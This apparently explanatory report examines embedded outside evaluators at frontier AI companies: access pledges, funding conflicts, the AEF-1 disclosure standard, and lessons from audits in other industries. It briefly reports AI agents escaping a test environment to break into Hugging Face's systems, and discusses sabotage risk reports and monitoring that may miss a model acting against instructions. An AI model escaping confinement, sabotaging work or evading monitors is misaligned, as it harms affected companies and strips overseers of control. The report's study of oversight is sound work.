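# Independent evaluators inside frontier AI companies: access, funding, disclosure and liability

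## What embedded evaluators are and what it means to fail an evaluation

An embedded evaluator is a member of an outside organisation who works inside an artificial intelligence (AI) company over time and assesses its models and practices. The few companies involved build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. In September 2026 two of these companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), pledged to give such evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. The pledges were voluntary, and the companies and the evaluators were still negotiating the terms in October.

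### Who tests frontier models, and how

Developers do most of the testing themselves. The late-2024 Mint article *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* opens with Newton Cheng of Anthropic launching a thousand copies of a model with instructions to break into simulated computers and websites. His team ran thousands of safety tests that October. At the time, no binding American rule required developers to run such tests or submit to outside ones. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the British third-party testing organisation Apollo Research, warned in the same article that without hard constraints, a company in a race can easily talk itself into cutting things short.

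Governments also test AI systems. Britain does so through its AI Security Institute, and the United States through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with which frontier developers have partnered. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists federal resources that no private firm can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing environments, and expertise in cybersecurity and in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

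Other evaluators are private outside organisations such as METR, an American non-profit that specialises in the risks of AI models. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), their specialist knowledge and different perspective let them think of new ways to probe a system.

An evaluation is a structured test or investigation of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Researchers usually give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses.

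An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. It may include evaluations, but an auditor can also spend weeks reviewing documents without ever using the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is close to this document-based kind of audit. A risk report is a developer's own written assessment of its safeguards and the dangers its models pose. In the report METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, along with other material, and METR assessed the argument.

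An incident investigation starts from something that has already gone wrong and works backwards through logs, messages and staff recollections. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. They carried out about 17,600 operations there, and Hugging Face had to rebuild around a third of its infrastructure, according to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*. METR later investigated the agents' behaviour.

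### The pledges of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down: the Hugging Face incident, and the fact that AI systems had begun to help build their own successors. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposed a three-step plan: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to having outside evaluators. The rest of the plan needs the consent of competitors and governments.

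Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a third-party team, and named METR as an example of an organization that might supply one. The team would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. It would examine the training process as well as finished models. The team would therefore combine audits, incident investigations and evaluations, a wide remit for people who have so far mostly worked from outside.

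Employee-like access means access to systems, documents and staff comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment team. CzechCrunch reported that the evaluators would get a desk, an access badge, a company laptop and the tools that Anthropic's internal risk teams use. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that they would also have the right to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, which is the power to decide what a report says and whether it appears.

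Amodei argues for embedded evaluators partly because Anthropic controls what it reports about its own models. Those reports already run to hundreds of pages, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as proof that a long report can still be incomplete. An outsider with access to the company can examine what it left out. In a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei described this as checking "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow.

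He also pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Embedded evaluators resemble these supervisors in where they work, but less so in what they can do. A bank supervisor works for a public authority, has legal powers over the bank, and keeps the post even if the bank dislikes the findings. Anthropic's evaluators come from private organisations that Anthropic selects, and the pledge gives them no power to order the company to do anything.

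Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the same day. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that he called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", with more information to follow soon. His post made no promise about publication. OpenAI addressed that some days later by endorsing "editorial independence" for assessors, a looser phrase than Amodei's, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes the bargaining that followed over both. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase. The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that they fell short of what Altman had pledged.

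Amodei has since called for federal legislation based on five principles, one of which is embedded evaluators (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, November 2026). He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with some such evaluators.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, between the two essays, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement with less detail than either essay. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

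The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) gives the wording of the four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work. The company will then work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who also assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

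This made outside auditing a common promise of the main American developers for the first time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord does not provide for a common auditor appointed by government or a single method of testing. The companies will meet among themselves to establish standards. None of the four layers requires the auditor to be embedded or specifies how much the auditor may see, who pays, or whether anyone outside the board reads the result. The auditor's job is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company can pass with weak controls that work as designed. The signatories did acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

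### Four things that people call failing

Strictly speaking, a failed evaluation is a finding that a model or developer does not meet a criterion set in advance. In the debate over AI, people use the phrase for at least four different findings, which call for different responses.

Failing an evaluation sometimes means that a model has crossed a danger threshold. The developer or a lawmaker defines in advance a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to give significant help to someone building a biological weapon, and the model turns out to have it. A model fails this kind of evaluation by being able to do the dangerous task, so a failure doesn't imply that anyone did something wrong. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, uses "fail" in this sense when it proposes that a developer pause certain work each time a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

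A safety claim can also lack support. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. That finding concerns Anthropic's argument and leaves open whether the model is dangerous. In another instance, METR questioned the method of a risk report but still agreed that the risk was low, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

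A company can also fail an evaluation by breaking its own policy. Frontier developers publish commitments about what they will do if a model reaches some level of ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets out additional safeguards for models that reach specified thresholds of capability and risk. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) described such commitments as early attempts, often rather vague, that companies would try out and revise. He thought this was the best hope of moving fast enough. But it also makes a breach hard to establish, and a company that can rewrite its commitments will seldom fail an evaluation against them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi observed that Anthropic can change the contents of the version it adopted in 2026 at any time, and read that version as a plan of action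 with no real commitments.

Finally, the company can breach a legal standard. In *AI #170*, thezvi reported that California and New York have statutes on frontier models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and that the Illinois legislature passed a variation, SB 315, that adds a requirement for third-party audits. A statute can also make it illegal for a company to break its own policy. California's requires large developers to comply with the safety framework they publish, so it matters which document a company publishes for that purpose. thezvi also relayed a complaint that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy.

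These findings can differ widely. Suppose a company called Larkspur has built a model called Heron. Larkspur has set a danger threshold of 25 successful break-ins out of 50 attempts on a simulated corporate network. It claims in its risk report that its monitoring software would catch Heron acting against instructions. In a voluntary policy, it promises outside testers 30 days with each model before release, and a state law requires it to report any serious incident within 15 days.

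- **Only the threshold is crossed.** Heron succeeds in 31 of the 50 break-ins. Larkspur predicted as much in its risk report, has installed the safeguards that its policy prescribes for such a model, and has met every legal deadline. The evaluators agree that the safeguards hold.
- **Only the claim lacks support.** Heron manages 4 break-ins. But the evaluators discover that Larkspur tried its monitoring software solely on clumsy misbehaviour that any software would have caught. The claim may still be true; Larkspur has no good evidence for it. Its policy and the law oblige it to write a risk report, and it wrote one.
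- **Only the policy is broken.** Heron manages 4 break-ins and the evidence about monitoring is sound. Larkspur, in a hurry, gave the outside testers 10 days instead of 30, and no law required it to give them any.
- **Only the law is broken.** The model, the evidence and the testing period are all in order, and a Larkspur lawyer sends the state an incident notice on day 22.

A statute might bar companies from releasing a model after "a failed evaluation" without defining the phrase. On one reading, the state would have to keep Heron off the market because a letter was late, even if the model were harmless. On another, Larkspur could release Heron because it scored only 4, even if nobody had properly tested the model's monitoring.

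### What the law can do with a failure

Lawmakers can attach consequences to such a finding in several ways. Suppose a criminal uses Heron to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues Larkspur.

To prove negligence, the hospital would have to show that Larkspur owed it reasonable care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and thereby caused the loss. A failed evaluation in Larkspur's files would help the hospital because it suggests that the company knew of the danger. A legislature could go further and create a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would assume after a failed evaluation that Larkspur had been careless unless the company proved otherwise.

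Strict liability makes a party responsible for harm even if it took reasonable care. American courts have long applied it to blasting with explosives, so a neighbour whose wall cracks does not have to prove that the blaster was careless. If it covered Heron, the hospital would still have to prove that the model caused its loss, but Larkspur's good test results would be no defence. A failed evaluation could still matter if the legislature applied strict liability only after one.

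A safe harbour is a rule that protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. Larkspur might escape the hospital's suit, for example, by showing that it had admitted qualified evaluators and passed their tests. The protection gives developers a reason to let evaluators in, but also a reason to look for a lenient one, because a pass becomes worth a great deal of money.

Prohibition takes effect before anyone is hurt, because the law forbids the company to release a model, or continue training it, until the model has met the criterion. Similarly, a drug company may not sell a new medicine before the regulator approves it. Anthropic has supported something in this direction. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government be able to step in when a developer deploys a system that poses serious risks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry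 To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A mistaken failure does much more harm under a ban than under a liability rule, because the ban stops a harmless model that would never have led to a lawsuit. But a court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and if the catastrophe is large enough, the developer may have far too little money to pay them.

The September pledges and the Accord left three questions open. The first is who pays the evaluators, given that the companies they examine also choose them. The second is what evaluators may publish, given that facts relevant to a model's danger can also be trade secrets. The third is what a reported failure means for the model, the company, and anyone the model has harmed.

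## Who pays the evaluator, and how payment can bend a verdict

A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can reward a favorable report simply by renewing the contract. Accountants face the same pressure when the companies whose books they check pay them, as do credit rating agencies when borrowers pay them to grade their bonds. An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates can lose money by reporting bad news, or by hiding it and being found out. Comparing the two losses shows when payment is likely to bias the verdict.

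### When shading a report pays

An evaluator shades a report by making it more favorable than the evidence warrants, which seldom requires an outright lie. The evaluator can pick an easier test, stop after the first clean result, or write that it found no evidence of a problem when it barely had time to look.

Suppose that Larkspur, the invented developer of Heron, pays an evaluator $2m a year (the figures are also invented), and the evaluator finds that Larkspur's monitoring software misses serious misbehaviour. Larkspur has a 90% chance of renewing the contract for another year after a favourable report, but only a 30% chance after an adverse one. An honest report therefore costs the evaluator an average of $1.2m (60% of $2m). If the evaluator softens the report, there is a 5% chance that someone will discover this, and lawsuits and lost clients would then cost it $10m. The average cost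 of softening the report is therefore $0.5m, which leaves the evaluator $0.7m better off than if it had reported honestly.

In general, shading pays when

(drop in the chance of renewal) × (value of the contract) > (chance of discovery) × (penalty).

An honest verdict would pay the evaluator better here only if the chance of discovery exceeded 12% or the penalty exceeded $24m. These thresholds count only one year of fees. If renewal meant five more years at $2m a year, an honest verdict would cost the evaluator $6m on average, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 60%.

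In AI that chance is probably low. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. If Heron passes and later does damage, the evaluator can plausibly say that no test would have predicted it. An accountant who overlooks missing cash would find it harder to make that excuse, because someone can eventually count the cash. A small evaluator also can't pay a $10m penalty if it doesn't have the money.

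Many evaluators took up the work because AI worries them, and they may never make such a calculation. But even if everyone is honest, Larkspur can still get a lenient verdict, because experts disagree about how much evidence is enough. Larkspur can read their past reports and hire the one who is easiest to satisfy.

### Random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks

Now suppose a public body draws Larkspur's evaluator by lot each year from a list of ten. This year's evaluator has a 10% chance of getting the job next year, whatever it reports. An adverse verdict costs it nothing, while shading its verdict still costs it $0.5m on average, so it is better off reporting honestly. The lottery also prevents Larkspur from choosing a lenient evaluator.

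Larkspur could still reward a favorable report this year with $1m of follow-up work. The evaluator would then risk $0.5m to gain $1m, so it would again be better off shading its verdict. A fixed fee that Larkspur can't top up removes this reward, provided that the ban on top-ups covers every kind of business between the two.

Re-checks raise the average cost of shading a verdict. Suppose a second team repeats a quarter of all assessments and spots shading four times out of five. A shaded verdict then has a 20% chance of discovery and costs the evaluator $2m on average. That is more than the $1.2m from a single renewal, even if Larkspur still picks the evaluator, but less than the $6m from a five-year relationship. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat combined random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks.

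All of these are harder to arrange for frontier AI than for factories. A lottery needs a list of interchangeable evaluators, and a team that specialises in biological weapons can't stand in for one that studies the internal workings of models. The list would also be short. CNBC (2026) reported that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and quoted Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania as saying that this group of organisations is "not robust enough right now". A re-check needs a second team with access as deep as the first team's, and two honest teams may reach different answers because the tests are so imprecise.

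### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator that takes no money can still have something to lose. Access to a frontier company gives it research material nobody else has, a reputation, and perhaps the attention of donors. If a non-profit values a year of access to Larkspur at $2m, and an adverse report cuts its chance of returning from 90% to 30%, it faces the same expected loss of $1.2m as the paid evaluator.

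Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, described this pressure in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Companies give access to their private models voluntarily, he said, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". A company can show displeasure by restricting a tester's access without ending it. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers, and its usage caps rule out large tests. Chan attributed both problems to access being voluntary. Nobody in the article claimed that a company had cut a tester's time as punishment for a bad report, and a rush to release would also shorten deadlines. But a tester who suspects punishment can't easily tell which is the cause, and the suspicion may be enough to soften the next report.

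A fixed fee doesn't stop a company from denying access to an evaluator who reports an unwelcome finding. Choosing evaluators by lottery helps only if the company must admit whoever is chosen. The evaluator needs a right of access that continues after such a finding. A law could grant that right, or a contract could guarantee a set term and a minimum level of access.

Still, an unpaid evaluator has two advantages over a paid one. It can keep paying its staff after a company shuts it out. If it is well known, it can also embarrass the company by telling the public what happened, and that prospect would make the company less likely to expel it.

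### Five ways to fund evaluators

Money for evaluators can come from the developer, donors, an industry levy, the state or insurers. The table shows who holds power over the evaluator under each arrangement.

| Source of money | Who can withdraw it | Who chooses the evaluator | What can still bend the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The developer | The developer | Hope of renewal or other business |
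| Philanthropy | The donors | The developer, by deciding whom to admit | Donors' investments; fear of losing access |
| Levy paid into a common pool | The legislature or regulator that sets the levy | The body that runs the pool, if it has that power | Lobbying by the industry as a whole |
| Government budget | The legislature or ministers | A public agency | Politics; fear of losing access if entry is voluntary |
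| Insurer | The insurer | The insurer | Competition for the developer's custom |

American accounting offers a model for the levy. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The listed companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, which rises with their market value, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget. A company can't stop paying because an inspection went badly. But the fee covers only the inspections, and listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

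A levy on AI developers could pay for both, but it would come from a handful of very large companies, while thousands share the accounting fee. Although no single company could cut off the money, a few together could lobby hard to shrink it.

Government funding frees an evaluator from relying on the developer's money but makes it depend on politicians, who may want their country's AI companies to beat foreign competitors. Funding alone also doesn't give the evaluator access to a company, so a public institute that depends on voluntary cooperation has the same reason as a non-profit to stay on good terms with the company.

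Insurers that have promised to pay for the harm Heron does have a reason to want accurate reports, because they lose money if they believe a shaded one. The usual precedent is steam boilers, which insurers inspected when they covered them. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* also draws on boilers, but takes as its model the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection associations, and argues for building trusted third-party institutions before the first disaster. It warns that AI could cause severe systemic harm as well as isolated accidents. Insurance is weakest against systemic harm. An insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to look for a catastrophe far larger than that.

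A state can also license evaluators and leave developers to pay them. Fathom, an American policy non-profit, promotes this arrangement. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that evaluators without government oversight could come to depend on the large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensed evaluators still want developers to renew their contracts, but they risk more by softening a verdict to please a client, because an evaluator that loses its licence loses all its clients at once.

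### METR and its donors

Donations pay for most of METR's work. It says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

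METR does accept one thing of value from developers, which is free use of their models, or what it calls "significant free tokens". It uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A displeased company could withdraw them.

METR announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71m in six months. It received $13.6m in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. The new money makes it much easier for METR to withstand a dispute with any one developer. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled the figure to an annual $142m, but donors can spread a commitment over several years, and METR may not raise as much in the next six months.

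The Protos article reports that in September the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately relies on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic. Bass said the Anthropic shares help fund two philanthropic bodies, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos did not verify this, but it cited a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved up to 0.8% of Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle. That holding could be worth over $7bn at the company's May valuation. If so, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost the vehicle more than $70m, about as much as METR raised over six months.

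Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. METR's published list of supporters names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, but it includes pooled funds and ends with "many others". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answered that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

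None of the critics has produced a case in which a donor asked METR for a more favorable report, and METR has published findings against Anthropic, including that the February risk report did not support one of its own main claims. But Moskovitz's reply doesn't settle the matter, because a foundation can make more grants when its shares rise in value. It therefore has an interest in the share price even if its founder gains nothing personally.

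Redwood Research's connection to Coefficient Giving is plainer. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood, which worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, runs on a $36m grant, and that the next wave of Coefficient Giving's money depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. Such funding may be most plentiful when AI companies are worth most, and could shrink after a disaster that lowered their share prices, just when the public most wanted an outside investigation.

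### Anthropic, Accenture and Faculty

Anthropic took the direct route with its first embedded evaluator. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The team will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1bn over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the investment as building capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture describes it as investment in AI safety, which could include much more than evaluation.

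Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's contribution directly because the work was important and urgent, and acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". In the long term, it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources, a position it had already taken in a June policy framework, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. For now, then, Anthropic chooses this evaluator and can withdraw the funding.

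Tom's Guide pointed out that Anthropic and Accenture already had a commercial partnership, which they announced in December 2025 and which includes a joint business group. An adverse verdict therefore puts more than the evaluation fee at risk. Suppose that Larkspur's evaluator also earns $20m a year from joint sales with Larkspur, and that an adverse report puts a tenth of this in doubt. The average cost of honesty rises from $1.2m to $3.2m, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 32% to make up for it. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was in a similar position because it also sold Enron consulting services.

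Accenture has annual revenue of about $70bn and can afford to lose any one client, so it could argue that payment does not sway its verdicts. But the people who write a verdict may depend on that client far more than their employer does. The evaluation business also shares a leader with the rest of Accenture, because Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, is also Accenture's chief technology officer. An evaluator in his team who reaches an unwelcome conclusion about Claude ultimately reports to someone with a stake in selling AI to Accenture's customers.

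The partnership isn't exclusive. Accenture can work for other developers, and Anthropic can admit other evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A second evaluator that has a different budget and can publish gives Faculty some reason to worry that a biased verdict would be discovered. However, it can check Faculty's findings only where both teams examine the same questions.

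### The AEF-1 rules and their critic

On the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations including METR and Transluce, published a letter setting out conditions that the arrangement would have difficulty meeting. More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They ask that frontier companies neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them, that the two have no other significant business with each other, and that no payment or reward depend on the findings.

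The letter permits direct fees. A ban on payments that depend on the findings wouldn't affect Larkspur's evaluator either, because its contract contains no such payment and its reward is having the contract renewed. Another of the letter's conditions is more relevant. The signatories want funding mechanisms that give evaluators confidence that they will "remain funded" after unflattering results, but they don't specify a mechanism.

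AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, is an example of more detailed terms. Its independence rule bars the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Its conflict rule mainly requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly, with the help of a checklist. The checklist includes whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors, and whether a competitor holds equity in the evaluator.

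The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has attacked both the Forum and its standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argued that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. His example was Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI and worked for the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, an evaluation organisation. Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that donors had given their shares to charity and that former employees had sold theirs, but he wrote that he objected to the structure, whatever the intentions of the people in it. He applied METR's own test for conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment, and asked how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell.

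In response, people involved in the Forum referred Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read it and published a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), on 3 December. It opens with an invented brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and founds an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job there at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

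Bak-Coleman's best point is about the word "simultaneously". An evaluator who left the company last month, or who starts there next month, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about interests going back 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that a METR evaluator who had previously worked at OpenAI contributed to a report covering OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. He also found that one member of the team behind METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. His source was the assessment's own disclosure section, where METR reported the talks although the checklist question did not require it to.

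Most remedies for biased payment also fail to cover job offers, because a job offer rewards a person and not the organisation. METR can refuse every dollar from Anthropic and still employ someone who hopes to work there. A simple fix would be to lengthen the look-back period and add a question about job talks. A duty to disclose would not stop evaluators from hiring from the companies they examine, and they will keep doing so because few other people have the skills.

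The other main loophole Bak-Coleman identified is that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under examination but doesn't expressly bar control by its competitors. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 Goodfire became one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work on that basis. An investor in Anthropic's position might prefer a harsh verdict on OpenAI rather than a lenient one. Bak-Coleman conceded that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He contrasted the Forum's approach with that of two American heart associations, which let a panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

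## Evidence from pollution audits, bond ratings and resident inspectors

There are too few frontier AI companies to run a proper experiment on who should pay their evaluators, but other industries have thousands of audits to compare. In a study of polluting factories in western India, economists and a regulator changed the audit rules for half the factories and kept them the same for the rest.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

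*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on two years of work with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the regulator.

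The court that set up this system had foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed new certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

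The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit, most of them textile factories. The economists picked 233 at random for a new set of rules:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the economists assigned to it at random.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but got no warning of the visits.
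- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old rules. The legal limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met it, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. In the auditors' reports, 73% of readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. A plant that narrowly complies is less likely to attract the regulator's attention, and an auditor can write down a reading just below the limit without measuring anything.

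Across all pollutants, about 29 in every 100 readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. Under the new rules, about 5 did, a fall of roughly 80%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms in Gujarat worked both at plants under the new rules and at plants that were not. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the rules did not work by attracting more honest auditors. This matters for AI because people often defend an evaluator by pointing to its staff's good character, but character does not explain why the same firms reported differently under different rules.

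Plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell, while air pollution barely changed. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, though the economists had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

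The dirtiest plants probably responded most because the regulator punished them most severely. When it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's utilities. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the share was under 10%, so they had little to fear from an honest audit.

### What the Gujarat experiment can't separate

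The 233 plants got all the new rules at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fixed fee or the re-checks. The sample was too small to test each rule separately.

Duflo and colleagues argued that each part of the reform depends on the others. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone re-checks a few readings. If nobody re-checks, the plant can bribe the auditor. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, an independent auditor has no more reason to take samples than a dependent one. The argument is convincing, but it rests on economic theory, and the experiment didn't test it.

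Two weaker pieces of evidence concern individual parts of the new rules. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported at plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But this pay began for all of these plants at once, so something else that changed at the start of the year could have caused the rise. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after a recent re-check of one of their clients there.

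This study therefore doesn't give an AI company reason to expect an 80% fall in false reports if it adopts only one part, such as paying its evaluators from a common pool while still choosing them. The economists gave pooled payment without random assignment as an example of a change that would probably fail by itself.

The experiment also lasted only two years, which gave the colleges little opportunity to become friendly with the auditors, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the two might eventually collude. About 30% of the plants filed no audit at all in a given year, under either set of rules. On the other hand, the economists estimated that the package cost only about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution was about $7,300, though they called these numbers far from definitive.

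### Bond ratings before and after borrowers paid

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once charged investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but borrowers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

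*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After the switch, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. An improving economy can't explain the change, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of those bonds too.

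The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the borrower $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The effect was modest, but Jiang and colleagues found it only where S&P had the most to gain, in bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, whose issuers had the strongest reason to want a better grade. If S&P had raised ratings because it had decided it was too strict, the ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

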